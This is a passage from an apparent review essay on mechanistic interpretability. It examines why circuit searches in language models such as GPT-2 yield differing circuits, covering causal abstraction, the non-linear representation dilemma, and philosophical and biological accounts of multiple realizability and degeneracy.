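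Transfer tests also find differences in ordinary tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of a task that differed in, for example, syntax or the number of people mentioned. Fewer than half of the transfers it tested were faithful, and for some pairs of variants neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. Failed transfer is better evidence of several mechanisms than low overlap alone, but it is not decisive. If a search kept only one branch of an OR gate, the resulting circuit would fail on any input where only the other branch is active.

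### Circuits that depend on the analyst

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model if they chose different but defensible settings. The question is also a legal one because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and a circuit might seem a natural way to do that.

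The study searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, following a plan fixed in advance. It varied the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is.

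Two randomly chosen settings gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) attributed the behaviour to a widely distributed circuit in early layers, and the second most common (28 per cent) to a sparse circuit in late layers.

Mahale proposes that a provider should file such a statement only if at least 80, 90 or 95 per cent of defensible settings produce it, depending on how much disagreement a regulator will tolerate. The IOI statement fails at all three levels, since even its simplest version, with only two possible values, reached just 73 per cent. The test is not part of the Act, but with it a regulator would not have to decide which settings are correct.

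The median overlap between circuits was only 4 per cent, mostly because the circuits differed so much in size. They had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection circuit overlaps with it by only 0.1 per cent. Calculated from the published sizes, the median overlap would be only 5 per cent even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one. So although the figure looks similar to the result from Chen, Jin and colleagues, it is almost no evidence of whether the circuits conflict.

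Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement between the statements. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the statement about early layers, while about three quarters of the sparse circuits led to late layers. An analyst who keeps more connections may be following the same computation further back. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of disagreement fell from 73 to 27 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 42 per cent of the time, so the searches do find something beyond chance. But 27 per cent is a lot of disagreement for a document that an auditor should be able to rely on.

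The most direct challenge to phantom specialization is a test of which prompts each circuit got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That is true, but many of the circuits were not faithful either. Their average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size, so those at the bottom of the range were barely better than guessing. Two circuits that are guessing agree only by chance, whatever the model does. More than half of the circuits also came from settings that used comprehensiveness, a metric of how much damage removing a circuit does. A circuit chosen this way is closer to a cut set than a path set, and it need not perform the task alone. Kappa was still below 0.05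 for the most accurate circuits, but there it depends on a handful of errors. By contrast, all the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared in their four larger models kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's result shows that defensible settings often yield circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour, but not that equally faithful circuits compute different things.

### Why the three studies disagree

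| | Chen, Jin and colleagues | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | IOI | Copying a word | IOI |
| What varied | Random start, overlap penalty | Word frequency, sample of prompts | Analysis settings |
| Ablation | Mostly zero | Mostly resample | Seven methods |
| What the search tried to match | Right answer | All next-token probabilities | Varied |
| Typical overlap | 4% with penalty, 18.5% without | 37–76% between bands | 4% (median) |

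The copying task has one simple rule, so one would expect more agreement on it than on IOI. But some experiments by Chen, Jin and colleagues show that the method matters a great deal, even when the model and task stay the same.

One experiment ran EdgePruning, another method that trains masks, several times with different random seeds, and varied how much of the model's behaviour a circuit had to match. When the circuits only had to get the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6 per cent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, it rose to 34 per cent. On a task about Python documentation, it rose from 11 to 34 per cent. This fits the counting argument, since each extra output that must match rules out more subgraphs. For example, a circuit that only has to make "Mary" more likely than "John" can leave out everything that makes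 a name more likely than a verb.

In another experiment, ACDC found different IOI circuits when the team changed only the order in which the search examined the heads in each layer. When the search replaced activations with ones from other prompts, 29 per cent of all the connections found appeared in every run. With zero ablation, this fell to 4 per cent, and the average circuit grew from about 350 connections to 2,200. This is probably because the search then has to restore the constant signals that zero ablation removes, and there may be many ways to do so.

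### Does mask training find a mechanism or build one?

Choosing which of 32,500 connections to keep is a form of training, even though the masks leave the weights unchanged, because the search adjusts whether each connection is on or off. A search that rewards right answers could therefore assemble a subgraph that solves the task in a way the full model never does.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that such methods can find real mechanisms. Its method, EdgePruning, gives each connection between components a mask value from 0 to 1. At 0.7, the receiving component gets 70 per cent of the normal activation and 30 per cent of the activation from a corrupted prompt. Training moves the masks towards 0 or 1 while keeping the output probabilities close to the full model's, and a threshold then determines which connections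 to keep. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, the method recovered exactly the right connections.

It also gave fairly consistent results in a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit that evaluates logical expressions from instructions and another that does so from examples, each with less than 0.04 per cent of the model's connections. The larger circuit contained 62.7 per cent of the smaller one's connections, and each worked well on the other's prompts.

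Those searches required the circuit to imitate the model's output, and the compiled transformers had a known circuit to recover. The searches by Chen, Jin and colleagues were less constrained. They optimised for the right answer, silenced everything outside the circuit and penalised resemblance to earlier results. If the explanation above is correct, the three-connection core they found uses a real effect of the weights, because head 10.7 does push down the names it attends to. But the core works only when the rest of the model is silent, so it is a poor explanation of how the full model uses those weights, even though it shows something they can do.

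One useful control would be to run the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights. If the search also found accurate circuits there, accuracy alone could not count as evidence of a learned mechanism. Another control would be to check whether each component behaves the same way in the isolated circuit as in the full model, for example whether head 10.7 attends to the same words.

### Variety in the network or in the method?

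Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why searches find different circuits: the search is unstable, many small subgraphs can reproduce a single computation, or the model has several independent pathways. They say that their evidence directly supports the first two. Their results are consistent with the third, but showing it would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

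The experiment would keep the 96 connections that circuits A and B share and remove the rest of A from the full model, then restore it and remove the rest of B, and finally remove both. If the behaviour survives either single removal but not the joint one, the model has two routes that can replace each other. If each single removal causes part of the damage done by the joint one, A and B carry shares of one signal. If even the joint removal does little, most of what distinguishes the circuits is unnecessary in the intact model, and the searches added it only to make the circuits work alone. The test should measure the logit difference as well as accuracy and use more than one kind of ablation.

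Some of the variety seems to come from the networks themselves. GPT-2 can lose any one connection of the three-connection core with almost no drop in accuracy, and circuits for different versions of a task can fail on each other's prompts. But the low overlap figures are poor evidence of separate routes. Méloux and colleagues could examine every possible subgraph of very small networks, and they too found many circuits that fit perfectly. Researchers can't do that with GPT-2, so they see only the circuits that a particular search reaches. None of the three studies has shown two separate, complete routes to the same answer on the same prompt in an intact language model.

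## Whether a network implements one algorithm

Makou and colleagues argued that circuits for their copying task can differ in most of their connections and still perform the same computation. If this were true of behaviours in general, an explanation could leave out the wiring and describe only the algorithm. The main formal test of such a description is causal abstraction, which requires a simple algorithm and the network to respond in the same way to matched interventions.

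### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the relation with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, answering yes if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and no if only one matches. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 whether the second does, and the answer is yes if B1 equals B2.

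Their small network for the task takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and begins with four neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Later neurons make the network output yes when h1 + h2 and h3 + h4 are both 0 or both above 0.

B1 corresponds to the pair of neurons {h1, h2}, not to any single neuron. Its value is "match" when h1 and h2 are equal and "mismatch" otherwise. An alignment specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable and how to translate that part's values into the variable's values.

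To test an alignment, researchers use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching guided by a hypothesis. They run the network on a source input, record the aligned neurons, and insert those values into a run on a base input. They then copy the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the two answers. Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair matches and the answer is no. In the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match. When B1 is copied from the source, the algorithm treats both pairs as mismatched, so its answer changes to yes. Copying h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 makes both sums 1, so the network's answer also changes to yes.

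Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The alignment above scores 100 per cent. Aligning B1 with h1 alone would score 69 per cent on random inputs, because h1 is 0 both for matching pairs and for the mismatched pair (0, 1).

In trained networks, variables rarely match groups of neurons this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no groups of neurons matched the variables, but directions in activation space did. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by learning a rotation of the activation space with gradient descent, while the network's weights stay fixed. It then exchanges values along the rotated axes instead of the values of individual neurons.

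### What merging components hides

The alignment of B1 merges two neurons into one variable and discards which of them was active. This loses no information that the later neurons use, because they depend only on the sum.

One variable can also stand for redundant components. Suppose heads A and B always carry the same signal. If a researcher aligns one variable with both heads and exchanges them together, the output changes as predicted, so the researcher doesn't need to choose between the circuits {A} and {B}.

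But this alignment doesn't show how A and B combine. In ordinary runs the two heads are either both active or both inactive, so exchanging them together gives the same results for an OR gate as for an AND gate. A perfect IIA for the algorithm therefore doesn't establish whether the behaviour would persist without A.

Intervening on the heads separately fills this gap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through the OR case. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the behaviour when run alone, and choosing the smallest leaves {A} and {B} tied. Setting A to 1 on an input where both heads would be 0 switches the output on, but the circuit {B} predicts no change. Only {A, B} predicts the results of all such interventions. The paper adds that this works because we know in advance which interventions separate the two pathways. In a large network, finding them is an open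 problem.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm built from logic gates and the location of each gate in the network. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

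They tested two strategies. The circuit-first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. The same neuron can often be read as more than one gate. If its value is 0, 1 or 2 when neither, one or both inputs are on, a threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. A reading of the whole circuit counted as valid if the gates were consistent with one another at every step.

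In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and search for neurons that match its variables. For the XOR network, Méloux's team tried every way of assigning the variables of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons, and kept the assignments with an IIA of 100 per cent.

| Strategy | What might be unique | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
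| Circuit first | The reading of a circuit | 536 valid readings per circuit on average |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm | Perfect matches for both candidates |
| Algorithm first | The algorithm's location | 159 perfect matches across the two candidates |

That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

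XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match. This probably inflates the counts but doesn't fully explain them. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these explanations are compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations. But if a signal passes through one layer and then the next, a researcher can control it in either layer, and both locations are correct. Their totals don't show how many matches are compatible in this way.

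The perfect matches suggest that one process fits several descriptions. They are not evidence of independent routes, because such routes would lower the scores. Suppose two routes run different algorithms and each sends a yes or a no to the output. When the right answer is no, an exchange in route 1 can make it send yes while route 2 sends no, and the first algorithm then predicts yes. When the right answer is yes, an exchange in route 2 can produce the same pair of signals, and the second algorithm then predicts no. The output can't match both predictions, so at least one algorithm scores below 100 per cent.

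### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS looks for variables along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In principle, any reversible map from activations to new coordinates is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

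1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

They consider these assumptions reasonable, and they prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

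The proof constructs the map so that every coordinate encodes the whole activation. This is possible because each input produces a different activation and there are far more real numbers than inputs. Any coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm, so each variable can be assigned one coordinate. An interchange intervention mixes coordinates from different inputs, which usually creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can send this combination to any unused activation, so the proof uses one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

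The map supplies the steps of the algorithm, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. A perfect score is therefore no evidence for any particular algorithm, because every other candidate algorithm would get one too.

The proof doesn't establish whether such a map can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. On the task with two pairs, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which could not do the task. Random networks fail the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply. In a trained network, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to indicate where the network used the variables. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so their scores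 gave no such indication.

They found the same problem in Pythia language models on the IOI task. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the two names were repeated. Non-linear maps aligned it almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but the most complex map scored close to 100 per cent both before and after that point.

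For the task with two pairs, one algorithm, which first copies the whole first object, stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because the network's activations seemed to contain the necessary information.

A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, but a sufficiently powerful map can find a variable that the network doesn't use.

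### Reasons for using linear maps

A rotation has too little capacity to store a large table of answers, but this alone doesn't justify the restriction, since a strict test can still miss how the network stores a variable. The better reason is that attention heads and MLP layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily read a variable that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do.

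The Pythia results provide some support. Unlike the complex maps, the linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

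Even a linear intervention can mislead in a redundant network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether DAS can change an answer by activating a pathway the model wasn't using. One reply was that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough for steering the model, but not for learning which pathway produced the original answer.

A linear search can also fail to find a variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a form of DAS to look for the carried digit in arithmetic problems. On 64 new pairs of problems, the exchange produced the predicted answer in only 1.6 per cent of pairs for one version of a model and 12.5 per cent for another. These low scores could mean that the model has no separate carry variable at that point, that it stores one in a form a rotation can't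 isolate, or that the search overfitted its training pairs, but they don't show which.

### New inputs, baselines and fixed maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and are inclined to accept that, with unrestricted maps, such a network implements every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense. But they deny that all these algorithms explain its behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. We couldn't predict this from an answer key that covers only shapes and faces.

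Sutter's team ran a test of this kind and found that the learned map's IIA was low when the IOI test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary test data had not exposed the problem, because the maps did well on new prompts that resembled the training prompts. A useful test should therefore change something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names. This would eliminate many answer keys, but two algorithms could still generalise equally well, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks.

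A baseline also helps, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends getting one by repeating the whole analysis on networks with random weights. In one of its experiments, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, an older language model, much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in randomised copies. By the same reasoning, an IIA of 85 per cent means little if the method scores 80 on a random network. This check would catch Sutter's non-linear maps, though it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both beat the baseline.

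*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) avoids learning a map. The method replaces some neurons with constants or with linear functions of the neurons it keeps, and builds the replacements into the weights of a smaller network. For example, if two neurons carry the same signal, one can replace the other. Each remaining neuron corresponds to the same neuron in the original network, so there is no learned map that could supply the answers itself. Interchange interventions can test the smaller network against the original, but someone still has to interpret the smaller network.

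Asiaee also identifies a source of spurious disagreement. Multiplying a neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what a ReLU network computes. But when a standard method that keeps the neurons whose activations vary most was applied to networks that differed only by such rescalings, the sets it selected had an overlap of 0.35, close to the roughly 0.33 expected by chance. Selecting neurons by a score that also took the outgoing weights into account gave the same set every time.

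An average IIA doesn't show which inputs an algorithm applies to. Suppose the inputs form two equal groups, and exchanges work within each group but never between them. The score is 50 per cent, the same as if a random half of all exchanges worked. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by linking two inputs whenever an exchange works in both directions, then looking for tightly linked groups. A network that uses different routes on different inputs could produce several such groups.

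In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that a network may have no unique explanation and ask whether two networks share an explanation. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. If two networks share an algorithm, the first should be no more similar to its own variants than to the second. Their score is 1 when this holds and 0 when a network's own variants are always closer to it than the other network is.

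They first tried this on transformers they built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The average score was 0.43 among four sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between those and two counting algorithms. On IOI, they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

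The comparison depends partly on the published circuit because it assumes that altering components outside that circuit leaves the algorithm unchanged. This assumption may be wrong, since those components may include backups and counterweights. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, so their activations could differ even if they solved the task the same way.

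## Multiple realizability and degeneracy

Sun and Toneva treat an algorithm as something that two networks with different parts can share. In the 1960s philosophers of mind began to think of mental states in a similar way. Pain, for example, might depend on one kind of physical state in a human and another kind in an octopus. If so, pain is multiply realizable, and each physical state that can play pain's role is a realizer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, this idea led to the most influential argument against an early view that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state.

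Redundancy inside a network resembles multiple realizability. If several attention heads can copy the right name, perhaps an explanation should describe the copying and leave out the heads. But the original argument was about mechanisms that differ from case to case, while redundant heads can all be active in the same case.

### The argument from many realizers

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) retells Hilary Putnam's example of a wooden board with two holes. One hole is round and 1 inch across, and the other is square with 1-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides fits through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. In principle, one could also derive this from the positions of all the molecules in the peg and the board. Putnam thought that derivation would be a terrible explanation, because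 it adds a lot of irrelevant detail and applies only to that peg. The explanation by size and shape applies to any rigid peg with the same dimensions.

Jerry Fodor made a related argument about scientific laws. Suppose psychology has a law "if P, then Q", where P has the physical realizers A1, A2 and so on, and Q has B1, B2 and so on. Physics might explain why each A leads to the corresponding B. Combining these results gives "if A1 or A2 or …, then B1 or B2 or …". Fodor denied that this is a law, because the items in each list have nothing physical in common. So physics could explain every individual case without capturing the pattern that the psychological law describes.

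Some philosophers concluded that psychology is autonomous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the strongest versions of this view, in which neuroscience neither can nor should guide the study of the mind. The equivalent for language models would be to study their algorithms and ignore their attention heads and neurons.

### Sober's reply and Ross's correction

Sober replies that a detail can be unwelcome and still explain something. The arrangement of the peg's molecules helps to explain why it fits, while its colour doesn't, because colour has no effect on the outcome. A general explanation covers more cases and a detailed one goes deeper, and Sober considers the choice between them a matter of taste. He also doubts that the word "or" disqualifies a law. Nobody objects to the law that water boils above 100°C at a certain pressure, though it covers 101°C or 102°C or any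 higher temperature.

Details can also change a prediction. Sober imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A1 or A2. The probability that a smoker gets lung cancer is then a weighted average:

P(cancer | smoking) = P(cancer | A1) × P(A1 | smoking) + P(cancer | A2) × P(A2 | smoking)

If half of smokers inhale carcinogen A1, which carries a 30 per cent risk of cancer, and the other half inhale A2, which carries a 10 per cent risk, the average risk is 20 per cent. But a smoker who knew which carcinogen she had inhaled would put her own risk at either 30 or 10 per cent.

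Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, objects that Sober is explaining the wrong thing. Putnam and Fodor accepted that physics can account for single events. Their argument concerned types of event, such as lung cancer in a population, and a low-level cause can explain too little about these. Removing the carcinogen A1 from every cigarette would prevent only the cancers that A1 causes, whereas stopping people from smoking would prevent nearly all the cancers in the example. Ross describes this as a difference in the scope of the causes' control. She argues that once researchers have chosen what to explain, which cause has the wider scope is an objective matter.

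The cause with the widest scope isn't always at a higher level. Between 75 and 300 gene mutations can cause the eye disease retinitis pigmentosa, and no higher-level property unites them as smoking unites the carcinogens. But they all lead to the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, so this shared step, which biologists call a final common pathway, explains nearly every case. Ross therefore rejects strict autonomy, and she also rejects the view that the lowest level always explains best.

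### Which differences count

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that many supposed examples of multiple realization involve physical differences that don't matter. For a difference to count, it must be relevant to the function and large enough to put the realizers in different scientific categories, so by this standard two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not two realizations of a corkscrew.

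Asiaee's rescaled neurons are the equivalent in a network, because rescaling changes the numbers but not the computation. Two networks that differ only in this way count as one realization of an algorithm, even if a search method selects different neurons in each.

Shapiro also posed a dilemma, which Boone (2019) discusses in *Functional Robustness*. If a difference between two things doesn't affect how they perform their function, it doesn't count as multiple realization. If it does affect how they perform it, they arguably belong to different kinds, like petrol and diesel engines, and so aren't two realizers of one kind.

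Boone answers that two systems can differ in a part that matters in both and still produce the same result, because other differences between them compensate. Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, uses examples from early vision to defend a similar position. He argues that different physical mechanisms in different species converge on common functions, and that scientists don't have to define those functions loosely to make them match.

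### Twenty million model circuits

Boone's evidence for compensation includes a small neural circuit in crustaceans that produces the pyloric rhythm. In this rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, and the resulting muscle contractions move food through part of the gut. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, investigated how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce the rhythm.

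They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different electrical properties. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to control the receiving neuron almost completely. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations and applied two tests.

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
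|---|---|---|
| Three bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the normal range on 15 features of the rhythm | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The normal ranges came from recordings of 99 lobsters. The second test eliminated 89 per cent of the circuits that had passed the first, but the remaining circuits still varied widely in design. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses still covered their full range of strengths. The seventh almost always had to be weak.

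Prinz and her co-authors then looked for circuits with nearly identical rhythms. For each of three reference circuits, they collected every circuit that differed from it by less than 10 per cent on every feature. Each reference had between 207 and 633 matches, and most synapses in these groups still varied over the full range.

The individual settings still matter. Circuits with the same synapses but different neurons could produce very different rhythms. According to Boone, copying a single conductance (how easily a type of ion flows through the cell membrane) from one working circuit into another would make the rhythm fail. Whether a value works depends on the circuit's other values.

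These simulations show what is possible, and real lobsters may vary less. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is adequate for finding out how real circuits are built. The commentary *Brain's Best Kept Secret* cites recordings from real animals that had the same rhythm despite structural differences. These recordings support the claim that different structures can produce the same rhythm, though not necessarily the enormous range in the simulations.

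### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists call this kind of variety degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined it in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. Their examples include different DNA sequences that encode the same protein and different patterns of muscle contraction that produce the same movement.

Redundancy in the narrow sense means that identical components do identical jobs. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) contrasts this with degenerate components, whose functions overlap only partly. *Networked buffering*, by Whitacre and Bender, adds that degenerate components respond alike only under some conditions. The broader sense of redundancy, in which several parts can produce the same output, includes both identical and degenerate components.

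The distinction affects how far a test result generalises. Heads that are exact duplicates can replace each other on any prompt, but degenerate heads may do so on IOI prompts and fail elsewhere. The IOI backups copy names much as the main name movers do, so they are close to duplicates on this task, but they could behave differently on other text. Repair by LayerNorm and anti-erasure neurons fits degeneracy better, because those parts work quite differently from the head they compensate for.

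Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, applies the concept to the brain. She cites brain scans of patients with damage to areas that healthy people use in tasks such as naming pictures. The patients performed the tasks at normal levels, but entirely different areas were active. Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who compared the scans, concluded that none of the usual areas was necessary.

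Figdor treats multiple realization as a special case of degeneracy. If two different systems perform a function at the same time, the function is degenerate but may not be multiply realized, because both systems contribute to a single performance rather than to separate performances with different realizers. A person's two kidneys aren't a case of multiple realization either, because they are duplicates.

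Figdor also describes a measure called the order of degeneracy, the number of completely separate structures that can each perform a function. She says researchers can determine this number by finding the fewest areas they must damage before performance suffers. In circuit terms, that minimum is the size of the smallest cut set.

The smallest number of removals that stops a behaviour is only an upper limit on the number of separate routes that produce it. For an OR gate with two inputs, both numbers are 2. A system that needs any two of A, B and C also takes two removals to stop, but any two of its minimal path sets share a component, so it doesn't contain two separate routes. The three-connection core in GPT-2 small tolerated the loss of any one connection but not of any two, so Figdor's method could suggest two independent routes where there is only a two-out-of-three pattern.

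### Exemplars and populations

If individuals perform the same function in different ways, a scientist has to decide which of them to describe. Fan distinguishes two approaches in *How to Explain Degenerate Mechanisms*. The usual one is to build an exemplar, a model of one typical individual, often from average measurements. The other is to build a large population of models and explain what they have in common and how they differ.

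An average can misrepresent every case it is computed from. Fan describes a study by Golowasch and colleagues, who generated many model neurons that fired one spike per burst and then built another from the average of their settings. That neuron did not fire one spike per burst.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a neuron works only if at least one of two conductances is 2 or less. Neurons with the settings (1, 9), (2, 7), (7, 2) and (9, 1) all work, but a neuron with their average settings, (4.75, 4.75), doesn't. On a graph, the working neurons form an L, and the average falls in the empty space between its arms.

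Fan's main example of a population is a study of the neurons that drive a leech's heart. Lamb and Calabrese generated more than 40,000 model neurons that reproduced the normal activity with different values of eight conductances. They then examined which conductances varied together and measured the effect of changing each one. When one conductance tended to rise as another fell, the two had similar effects on the activity and could compensate for each other. Conductances that rose together had opposite effects.

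Researchers can use such a population to answer questions that they can't answer with an exemplar. Raising sodium conductance by 20 per cent would change firing by different amounts in different leech neurons, because the effect depends on each neuron's other conductances. But if several conductances compensate for each other, changing them all as a group might have much the same effect in every neuron. Fan presents this as a possibility, not as a result of the leech study. The method also requires a fairly simple mechanism that scientists already understand well.

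Combining circuits from different searches can fail much as averaging neurons does. In the two-out-of-three system, the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} all work, but no component appears in all three, so keeping only what they have in common leaves nothing. Makou and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their larger models, where the connections common to all five conditions performed worse than the full circuits.

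However, the circuits from one network are not a population in Fan's sense, because each of Fan's models stands for a whole individual, whereas the circuits extracted from GPT-2 are parts of the same individual and can affect one another. Fan covers only differences between individuals and leaves degeneracy within an individual to later work. Fan also suspects that populations of models are less suitable for representing the physiological changes that keep one individual functioning. Networks trained from different random seeds would fit the method better.

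### Redundancy at a single moment

Figdor's definition of degeneracy covers three situations, and a network can be in any of them.

| Situation | Biological example | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems | Lobsters with different synapses and the same rhythm | Two models that solve IOI with different heads |
| One system at different times | A brain that recovers a function after damage | GPT-2 small before and after the removal of its name movers |
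| One system at one moment | Two brain systems that perform a function together | Two heads that copy the same name on the same prompt |

Runs on different prompts also belong in the second row, even though the weights stay the same. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head from Pythia-160M, for example, the neurons that did most of the repair varied from prompt to prompt.

The classic argument applies easily to the first two rows. The third is harder because Sober, in setting out the argument, treats the realizers as mutually exclusive, so each case has exactly one. Ross similarly says that multiple realization isn't visible in a single case, since it involves variation between cases. If heads A and B both copy "Mary" on the same prompt, they aren't alternatives in this sense.

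If we list the realizers as "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together", they are exclusive again, but the realizer on this prompt is "A and B together". An explanation that mentions only A therefore describes a different realizer. Multiple realizability may justify leaving out both heads and describing only the copying, but it doesn't justify including one head and omitting the other.

Generality also matters less when a researcher wants to explain one answer to one prompt. There is only one case to cover, so Ross's scope of control doesn't favour the higher-level description. Scope matters again when the aim is to explain a behaviour over thousands of prompts, and the heads that contribute most to the output differ from prompt to prompt.

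Putnam had another reason for preferring higher-level explanations, which does apply to a single moment. He approvingly quoted Alan Garfinkel's remark that a good explanation is "invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". If the two heads form an OR gate, "at least one head copies Mary" remains true and still accounts for the answer after someone removes head A, but "head A copies Mary" becomes false.

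That statement contains an "or", which Ross would normally count against it, because she objects that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list of alternative causes. For two heads, the meaning is clear enough. The only way to make "A or B is active" false is to switch off both, and the three ways to make it true all produce the same output in an OR gate.

An explanation can also avoid choosing between the heads by citing a final common pathway. The last residual stream in a transformer is always such a pathway, but every behaviour passes through it, so citing it explains very little. A particular direction in the stream would be more informative if both heads wrote the name along it. Changing the signal in that direction would then control the answer, whichever head had supplied the name.

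Sober's defence of detail applies most directly, because he was writing about single events. "The model copied Mary" is true whether one head or two did the copying, but the two cases differ in what happens if one head fails. Only an account that includes the heads can express this difference.

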